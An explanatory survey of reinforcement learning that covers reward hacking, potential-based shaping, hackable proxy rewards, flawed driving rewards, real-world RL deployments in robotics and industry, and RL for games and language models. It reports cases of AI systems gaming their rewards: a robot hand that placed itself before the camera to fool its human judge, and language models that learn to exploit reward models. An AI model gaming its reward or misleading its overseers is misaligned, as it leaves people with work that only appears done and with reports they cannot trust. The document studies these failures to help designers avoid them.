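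Training an agent on human approval makes the human judge part of the specification. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The judge approved of clips that looked like grasping, and training strengthened whatever behavior had produced them. This didn't require the agent to understand that it was deceiving anyone. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

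### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

Of these causes, only bad shaping has a mathematical remedy, the bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved safe. The score Φ is called the potential. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

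Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This requires the potential to stay bounded and be zero in any final state. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best, how the others rank, or the gaps between them.

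In lecture slides that share the paper's title, Klassen (2016) illustrates the difference with a bicycle that earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point with each step. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forwards and a step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can do better by going back and forth forever. With a potential that rises by 3 at each step towards the goal, the bicycle also loses 3 points when it moves back. It then loses 2 points over the two steps, as it did before shaping. Klassen took the idea from a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle earned reward for driving towards its goal but lost none for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

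Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless, but after any other kind of change, the best policy under the new rewards may be worse at the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The guarantee is limited because it preserves what is optimal under the designer's original reward, whether or not that reward is right. CoastRunners had no reward for finishing, so OpenAI would first have had to write one. The Lego researchers did have a correct reward for stacking, and adding a potential-based bonus for height would have kept stacking optimal even if the bonus measured the wrong face of the brick. The method couldn't have helped with the summaries, where ROUGE was the main reward, or with the hand that fooled its judge.

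Potential-based shaping does not ensure that the agent finds the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial estimates of Q. The bonuses therefore amount to a first guess at Q, and a poor guess can slow learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports only marginal gains in learning speed over ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid, although the results depended much less on the size of the bonuses.

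### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy reward is the measurable quantity that training actually maximises in place of what the designer wants. Skalse and colleagues asked when improving a policy according to the proxy could make it worse according to the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

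J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though their true reward is twice as large.

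Ignoring small differences is risky too. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

These examples assume that the robot always makes the same choice. If it can choose at random, even the first proxy fails. A robot that always cleans just the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the attic and kitchen 80% of the time and does nothing otherwise (1 versus 0.8 on average), but its true score is lower (1 versus 1.6).

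Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent may follow any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the two rewards are unhackable and each distinguishes between some policies. Take a policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both.
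2. Let the agent follow the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises steadily from the lowest possible to the highest under both rewards.
3. For any third policy, find the λ at which the mixture ties with it under the true reward, and the λ at which it ties under the proxy.
4. If those two values differ, a mixture halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other. The pair would then be hackable, which contradicts step 1.
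5. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The result still holds when we consider only policies that are close to optimal or close to deterministic. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does help, because a useful unhackable proxy then always exists. However, deep RL methods that adjust a policy's probabilities search a continuous range of policies.

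The theorem shows only that a harmful trade is possible, and a training run may never reach it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if its only fault is to undervalue some wonderful behaviour that the agent is unlikely to find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They add that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

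*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what designers worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the one in use before RL, and assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated under it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy. The summaries illustrate this if we treat readability as the true reward and the imitation model as the reference, since training on ROUGE lowered readability from 6.76 to 4.18.

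### Rewards that experts wrote

Knox and colleagues examined reward functions from 19 published papers on RL for self-driving cars. They devised eight checks, most of which don't require training an agent. Four look for definite faults: unsafe shaping, a ranking of outcomes that people would reject, a tolerance for risk that people would reject, and loopholes an agent could learn. The other four look for warning signs, such as missing or duplicated considerations.

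At least 13 of the 19 reward functions contained shaping. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely. Eight definitely used shaping, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

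For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate both returns for nine papers. In seven of them, the car that crashed scored higher because it collected more reward for progress on the way than it lost in the collision.

The third check asks how often a car may crash before staying parked becomes the better choice. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. The break-even point is where

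return for parking = p × (return for a successful trip) + (1 − p) × (return for a crash)

With invented returns of 0 for parking, 100 for success and −900 for a crash, driving and parking have the same expected return when p is 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, driving has the higher expected return as long as the car covers more than 95 km per crash. Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would give driving a higher expected return than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American does.

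One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. Lenient penalties may also help early in training, because a car that loses too much reward in every crash may learn not to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves, as long as the final reward reflects the risk people would accept. These research projects didn't put dangerous cars on the road, but they show that experts can publish a reward function without noticing which behavior it ranks highest.

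Engineers don't yet use these checks routinely. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It also notes that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people write reward functions for a much simpler task. An agent on a small grid has 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Each of the 30 participants had an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues call the participants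 experts, though most were PhD students and seven were undergraduates.

Participants could have used a correct reward function that simply gave a reward of 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy failed in at least some layouts of the grid. Many of these reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners but failed when they were in opposite ones, so a test on one layout could easily have missed the fault.

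One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty, reasoning that quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of situations seems sensible. The agent collects 0.3 at nearly every step there, while a trip to the food risks a run of negative rewards.

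Booth and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in 83% of participants, who judged how good each situation was by itself. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The same oversight makes it easy to miss that the boat's loop is profitable, since 4 points look trivial beside 100 until they are added up over repeated laps.

Most participants also adjusted their rewards to suit one algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward function that did much better than their submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms.

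A larger computer experiment tested 5,196 reward functions with Q-learning. Their rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost no correlation (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings). Trial and error can therefore produce a reward function that works only with the settings its designer used. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

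### Flawed rewards and actual gaming

A flawed reward function doesn't always lead to gaming. Irpan believed that poor local optima are much more common than reward hacking. He relied on experience and gave no counts, but the driving papers offer some support for his view. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked, yet Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars' behavior.

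They suspect that designers had already found the worst loopholes by trial and error and changed the rewards to close them. All eight research groups that described their process to them had worked this way. If so, published results understate how often gaming happens during development. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, written eight years after Irpan's essay, calls reward hacking a practical daily issue.

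The two failures can also hide each other. An agent stuck in a poor local optimum may never find the loophole in its reward, so the lack of an exploit is no evidence that the reward is sound. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers typically train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to tune the reward. If so, a loophole that the shorter runs missed may appear only after the designers have finished tuning.

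## Where has deep RL worked in physical and industrial systems?

People use "real-world success" for a robot that once crossed a laboratory and for one that customers can buy. Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, separate such cases with a six-level scale, based on where the developers showed that their method worked:

| Level | Where the method has worked |
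|---|---|
| 0 | In simulation only |
| 1 | In limited laboratory conditions |
| 2 | In diverse laboratory conditions |
| 3 | In real operation, under confined conditions |
| 4 | In real operation, under diverse and representative conditions |
| 5 | In a commercial product |

The scale measures how mature a method is, not how hard its task is. The grades are estimates because many papers describe only one real-world trial.

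### Walking on four legs

Walking quadrupeds are the clearest case of deep RL reaching level 5. Several companies, including ANYbotics and Boston Dynamics, use it in robots for work such as industrial inspection. The training usually goes like this:

1. Engineers build a simulator of the robot. They often fit a model of the motors to measurements from the real machine, because a motor doesn't deliver exactly the force that the controller requests.
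2. They apply domain randomisation to friction, masses and other properties.
3. A "teacher" policy learns to walk by RL, usually with PPO. The simulator gives it privileged information that no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground and the contact at each foot. The terrain gets harder as the teacher improves.
4. A "student" policy learns to copy the teacher, using only signals that the real robot's sensors provide. Its input includes a history of recent readings.
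5. The student runs on the real robot without further training.

In its simplest form, step 4 is supervised learning. Training adjusts the student to minimise the average of

[ student's action (recent sensor readings) − teacher's action (sensor readings, true terrain) ]²

The student needs the history to detect conditions such as a slippery floor, because a single reading of the joint angles can't reveal that a foot has just slid further than expected. Splitting the work also makes exploration easier, since the teacher doesn't have to infer the ground conditions while it learns to walk, and the student has a correct action to copy at every step.

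A student policy without cameras can detect a stair only by touching it, so later robots use depth images or maps of the ground's height, often with the same teacher–student method. Tang and colleagues attribute the success of walking robots partly to cheap standard hardware and to physics that is fairly stable and easy to simulate. Most of these robots' policies depend on shaped rewards that took a lot of engineering.

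In 2018, Irpan cited Boston Dynamics as a company that built impressive robots mostly with classical control. The company has since added RL to the controller of Spot, its four-legged robot. Boston Dynamics' *starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* explains that Spot used to run dozens of model predictive controllers at once, each planning a different pattern of steps, and pick the plan with the best score. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls this way, but the method used a lot of the robot's computing power, and a change to the scoring that fixed one kind of fall could cause another.

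In the new design, a learned policy handles the part of Spot's strategy that engineers found hardest to program, and the existing model-based controller still handles what it does well. Spot therefore no longer has to run many planners in parallel. The policy trained in more than a million simulations with random stairs, roughness and friction. It was rewarded for following navigation commands, staying upright and avoiding collisions.

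Testing was as important as training. After checking the policy in hundreds of simulated scenarios, the company ran it on a fleet of its own robots for more than 2,000 hours a week. Engineers recreated falls in the simulator and added them to the training or test set. Even at this scale, improvements take time to detect, because if each robot falls once every 400 hours, the fleet has only about five falls a week.

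Boston Dynamics then shipped the policy to customers in a software update. It reports fewer falls, even on very slippery ground, but gives no rate. The reversal since 2018 is real but partial, because the product still uses model predictive control. The company acknowledges that the combined system inherits the limits of the model-based part.

Researchers have also replaced the whole walking controller. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an end-to-end policy that runs Spot at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. The researchers measured the gap between simulation and hardware by statistically comparing data from the two.

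Two-legged robots are harder to control than four-legged ones because they fall over more easily. Tang and colleagues found fewer and more limited real-world results for them. In *deployment ready rl pitfalls lessons and best practices*, a talk from the robotics company Humanoid, the speaker said the methods carry over from quadrupeds, but usually with less precision and smoothness. The speaker named Boston Dynamics' electric Atlas, which walks, runs and dances smoothly, as an exception.

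### Cooling, balloons, plasma and drones

Google's data-centre cooling was one of the few applications on Irpan's list. DeepMind reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. In 2018 the system began to control the cooling directly, with average savings of about 30%, and Google said then that it was running in several data centres. Every five minutes the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings, and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. It discarded actions whose effects it couldn't predict confidently. The plant's own control system checked every instruction against limits set by the operators, who could take over at any time.

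This design has more in common with model predictive control than with DQN. The model doesn't always need to be a deep network. Lazic and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), used a linear model to control the air on a Google server floor. After a few hours of exploration, their controller was more efficient than the existing ones.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports trials of a successor to Google's system at two other facilities. The agent learned from past records to reduce energy use while staying within equipment limits. It used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than the existing rule-based control. The trials don't show whether the sites kept using it.

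Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, used stratospheric balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no engines and could steer only by rising or sinking into a wind that blew the right way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020), Bellemare, Candido and colleagues trained a policy to keep a balloon within 50 km of a ground station. The reward was highest inside that radius, fell with distance outside it, and was reduced when the balloon used power. Training used historical winds with random variations added, because forecasts are often wrong. Separate safety rules could override the policy to protect the balloon.

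In a 39-day test over the Pacific, the learned controller kept balloons in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for Loon's hand-designed algorithm, a difference of about 1.7 hours per day. This is unusually strong evidence because both controllers flew real balloons in the same region over the same weeks. Loon used the learned controller at several locations around the world, but Alphabet announced in January 2021 that it was closing the company because the business wasn't viable.

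Controlling a fusion plasma requires much faster decisions. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma with magnetic coils. Engineers normally design separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a single policy that replaced these controllers on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The reward measured how closely the plasma matched its target shape, position and current, and penalised undesirable conditions. Training episodes ended early if the plasma entered states that the simulator modelled badly, so the policy learned to avoid those states.

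The machine's conventional controller formed the plasma before handing control to the policy. The policy produced several shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. This showed that RL could simplify controller design, but not that RL controllers were generally more accurate. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), acknowledged that RL had significant drawbacks compared with conventional feedback control. It improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and tested the new controllers on TCV. Both papers describe experiments on a research machine, not the routine operation of a power plant.

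In drone racing, RL had a clearer advantage over conventional control. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions on an indoor course and won 15 of 25 races. Its training rewarded progress towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view, and penalised crashes and abrupt commands. The policy set the total thrust and rotation rates, which a conventional flight controller converted into motor commands. The team also used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors in motion and vision.

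Tang and colleagues explain that RL can optimise the whole race directly, whereas a conventional system usually plans a path and then tries to follow it. They also say that such policies are less robust than human pilots. Swift, a research system, lost four races by hitting a gate and four by colliding with its opponent, and unlike the humans it couldn't continue after a crash. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi. Its network was trained by RL and controlled the motors directly.

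### The dispute over chip placement

Google also applied RL to laying out computer chips, and researchers still disagree about how well it works. A block of a chip can contain hundreds of large components called macros, mostly memory, and millions of small standard cells. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained an agent to place the macros one at a time on a grid. A conventional method then placed the standard cells.

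Fully evaluating a chip layout takes hours in commercial design software, so the agent's reward was a proxy based on estimated wire length and congestion. The paper reported that the agent, after practising on other chip blocks, took under six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. Google used the agent's layouts in its TPU chips for AI.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt missing parts of Google's published code and tested it on public designs. Commercial software usually did better, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. The proxy also correlated poorly with the quality of the finished layouts. The code used starting positions from a commercial tool, which the original paper hadn't mentioned. Igor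 Markov, a chip-design researcher at the software company Synopsys, made similar criticisms in *The False Dawn* (2023) and argued that the original paper left out too much for others to reproduce its results.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues hadn't run the method as published. They said Cheng's team hadn't pre-trained it on other chips, had used far less computation to collect experience, had stopped some training runs too early, and had tested it on designs that used older manufacturing technology. Goldie and colleagues also said that the starting positions served only to group the standard cells and weren't necessary for good results.

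Google's main evidence is that it kept using the system, now called AlphaChip. It reported that AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in a third, where it reduced wire length by 6.2% compared with human experts. This is strong evidence that the layouts were good enough to manufacture. However, the critics asked whether RL beats the best alternative algorithm given the same computation, and a comparison with human experts doesn't test that. A fair test would need Google's pre-trained agent, modern designs that both sides can inspect, and well-tuned simulated annealing.

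### Robots that handle objects

Tang and colleagues judged in 2024 that RL was less mature for handling objects than for walking. Object handling worked best when engineers could list the objects and tasks in advance, as in grasping or assembly. Contact between objects is hard to simulate, and it is hard to write a reward that covers everything a household robot might have to do.

Developers have since made progress by applying RL to robots that already do the task fairly well. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers first train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, then improve it with RL. Irpan suggested this order in 2018.

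Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained such a model to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The reward is simple. Every step costs 1 point, success ends the episode with no further cost, and failure brings a large penalty. People decide whether each attempt succeeded. A critic learns to predict the value V, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The method then scores each action by its advantage:

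A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Suppose the critic predicts that the robot will need 300 more steps, and 50 steps later predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the advantage exceeds a threshold, the method labels the action "positive", and otherwise "negative". The VLA trains on all the data with these labels as an extra input, so it learns from failures as well. When it runs, it receives the label "positive" and produces the kind of actions that had that label in training. A person can also take over during an attempt, and the method always labels those corrections "positive".

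The researchers compared the model with an earlier version of itself, which had trained on demonstrations but had not yet practised on the robot. Practice more than doubled the number of successful espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which the researchers tested with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. It also assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory, succeeding about 90% of the time at folding and at labelling within ten minutes.

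Another experiment targeted a single fault, which was that the robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised its success rate under a strict standard to 97%. PPO did much worse on ordinary laundry with the same data and stayed stable only when each update was very small. Amin and colleagues note that people still had to label the results, reset the scene and step in when things went wrong, so larger-scale practice would need a lot of labour.

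In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one VLA on 16 robots at the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots restocked shelves, made tea, cocktails and juice, and packed shoes. They shared their experience, and a central computer regularly sent them an improved policy. The reward was 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. After four hours, or about 60 robot-hours, the average score across eight tasks was 0.95.

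On the four longest tasks, the score was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for imitation alone and 0.79 for RL on existing recordings. Physical Intelligence's method scored 0.77, but AgiBot's researchers had adapted it themselves to learn several tasks at once, so this is not a neutral comparison. The scores for long tasks are averages over the steps within each task, with half marks for a step that needed a second try, so 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the drinks came out right. If a task had eight steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, all eight would succeed in 47% of attempts.

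*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) takes this approach further, training on up to 96 robots without extra expert demonstrations. Robots could save time by practising in a world model, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy may exploit the model's errors and appear to earn more reward than it would on a real robot.

### Failures per shift

A robot with a high success rate by laboratory standards can still fail often enough to cause frequent stoppages on a production line. In March 2026 Xiaomi tested a humanoid robot that places nuts in its car factory. Soha's *Robot hình người Xiaomi tự lắp ráp ô tô điện* (2026) reports that the robot worked autonomously for three hours, placed the nuts correctly on both sides of the station 90.2% of the time, and kept up with the line's fastest cycle of 76 seconds. The robot combined a 4.7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model with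 RL. A controller trained by RL in simulation and a conventional optimising controller helped it keep its balance.

By July the success rate had risen to 98%, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Clubic's *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026) credits a combination of vision, touch and RL, so the improvement can't be attributed to RL alone. The robot also sorted flexible parts with 90% success.

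An eight-hour shift has time for 379 cycles of 76 seconds. At a 90.2% success rate, the robot would fail about 37 times per shift, and at 98% about 8 times, or once an hour. It would need a success rate of 99.74% to fail only once per shift.

*Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reported in November that the robots had worked a full shift sorting parts. The 98% figure is for placing nuts, so it doesn't show how often the robots failed during that shift. Maxam also reports that the robots' newer model learned from 100,000 hours of robot data, but Xiaomi (2026) describes this data as mostly recordings of movements made without a robot, with a smaller amount of robot data.

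AgiBot reports higher success on a simpler job. Its robots take tablets from a conveyor belt, put them into testing machines and sort them at a factory owned by Longcheer, a Chinese electronics manufacturer. AGIBOT (2026) announced in April that the robots succeeded "over 99%" of the time and handled about 3,000 tablets a shift. The company listed RL as one part of the system, along with checks in simulation and on-robot computing. A copy of the announcement from the news agency AAP gives the rate as over 99.9%, which would lower the maximum from about 30 failures a shift to about 3.

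In June AGIBOT (2026) reported a 99.99% success rate over 64,828 tasks at the same factory, which implies about six failures in six days. RL was probably part of that system too. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes an earlier pilot at Longcheer in which AgiBot's robots learned through RL on an active production line. But none of these reports compares the robots with and without RL, so we can't tell how much RL contributed to the 99.99% rate.

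The number of failures per shift also depends on what AgiBot counts as a task. Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* says the robots inspected more than 17,000 tablets. If the task and tablet totals both cover the whole run, each tablet involved almost four tasks.

| Robot and job | Reported success | Operations per shift | Failures per shift |
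|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, nuts, March 2026 | 90.2% | 379 | 37 |
| Xiaomi, nuts, July 2026 | 98% | 379 | 8 |
| AgiBot, tablets, April 2026 | over 99% | 3,000 | up to 30 |
| AgiBot, tablets, June 2026 | 99.99% | 3,000 tablets | 0.3 to 1.1 |

The last row uses April's figure for output. Its lower value applies if 99.99% is the rate per tablet, and its higher value applies if 99.99% is the rate per task. The table also shows why success rates for different jobs aren't directly comparable. At exactly 99%, AgiBot's robots would fail more often per shift than Xiaomi's at 98%, because they handle about eight times as many items.

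These figures come from the robots' manufacturers, but the deployments are growing. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Deploys Robots on Smartphone Production Lines* (2026) reports a plan to put dozens of AgiBot's robots on another manufacturer's smartphone-testing lines.

### Where RL is still marginal

Commercial robots that drive around buildings mostly used conventional mapping and planning in 2024, according to Tang and colleagues. RL could do better in cluttered spaces, but its behaviour was harder to explain and guarantee. RL had also achieved little in physical work with people, since people are hard to simulate and trial and error around them is slow and risky. Its use in teams of robots was mostly at the research stage. Long household tasks remained difficult, though the laundry and drink-making results show some progress.

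According to the survey, RL for city driving remained limited to simulation or "strictly confined field tests". In one of its examples, a car learned to follow a lane, with a reward for the distance it covered before its safety driver intervened. In another, 100 cars used a learned policy to adjust their speed and smooth the flow of traffic, within fixed safety limits set by engineers.

That verdict is now too strong for RL used as a later stage of training. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues combined RL with imitation learning on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. In simulation, this reduced failures in the most difficult situations by over 38% compared with imitation alone. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model for driving that first learned from recorded examples. RL then improved its written reasoning and made its actions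 more consistent with that reasoning. Nvidia then tested the model in a car on city streets, but these tests don't show that a car can learn to drive safely in a city mainly through RL.

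## How did RL come to solve hard problems in games, mathematics and programming?

Robots gather experience slowly, and a person often has to judge whether they completed the task. Board games and video games avoid both problems because a computer can run thousands of games at once and determine the winner from the rules. This let DeepMind and OpenAI give their agents far more practice than any human could get. RL later succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result, but that training started with a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

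### Millions of games

An agent that plays against itself wins about half its games, so it keeps getting both good and bad examples to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol four games to one.

AlphaZero, which followed in 2017, started from the rules alone. Its training repeats a cycle:

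1. A network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who will probably win.
2. A tree search uses those estimates to explore several hundred continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the final result. The next games use the improved network.

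The search always gives the network something slightly better than its own play to imitate, so the network and the search improve together.

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder because players can't see the whole map and make thousands of decisions before anyone wins. OpenAI Five, a team of five agents, beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, in a version of the game limited to 17 characters. The agents were also rewarded for partial progress, such as killing enemies. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating recorded human games before it began RL. Agents trained by plain self-play can cycle through the same strategies, since a strategy that beats the latest opponent may lose to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players.

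| System | Game | Starting point | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | Human games | 30 million self-play games to train its judgement of positions |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess | Rules only | 44 million games in nine hours |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Random play | 45,000 years of play in ten months |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II | Human games | Up to 200 years of play per agent in an early version |

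### Language models make the first attempt

AlphaZero could start by playing at random, because even a badly played game of chess sometimes ends in checkmate. A language model couldn't start learning mathematics from random output. It acts by choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of just 20 tokens, and nearly all are gibberish. An untrained network would never write a correct solution, so it would never earn a reward.

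Pretraining removes this obstacle. The network first learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. It can then make sensible attempts at a problem, and RL can strengthen the ones that are correct, since some will be. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the mathematics and code in its base model's training data enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, which RL could then pick out. In 2018, Irpan had suggested using RL in this way, as a fine-tuning step.

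Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2025 essay "The Second Half" that RL finally works, because one recipe now handles tasks as different as software engineering, competition mathematics and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. The recipe is to pretrain a model on language at a large scale and let it reason before it acts. RL depends on an algorithm, an environment and the agent's prior knowledge. Yao wrote that researchers had spent decades mostly on the algorithm, but prior knowledge turned out to matter most. He expected progress to depend more on choosing what to measure than on inventing training methods.

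Yao claims that the same recipe works on many tasks. Training a model on one task may still do little to improve its performance on the others, as Xi and colleagues found with small models.

The first widespread use of RL on language models had no automatic check at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of people's preferences:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers fine-tune the pretrained model to imitate them.
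2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and people say which they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%.
4. RL, often PPO, trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

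With this training, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) gave answers that people preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The penalty in the last step is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a language model that moves far enough from its starting point can produce text that scores well but that people dislike.

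### Checking answers by program

A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with an automatic check. DeepSeek used such rewards to train R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters, without showing it any worked examples beforehand. A program compared the model's final answer to each mathematics problem with the correct one, and ran its solutions to coding problems on test cases. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that the model being trained learns to exploit them in long training runs.

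The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) had introduced as a cheaper alternative to PPO. PPO normally needs a critic, often about as large as the language model itself. GRPO does without one by having the model answer the same question several times and using the group's average as the expected reward. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

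Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all of them more likely or all of them less likely. With four answers, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives:

| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
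| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
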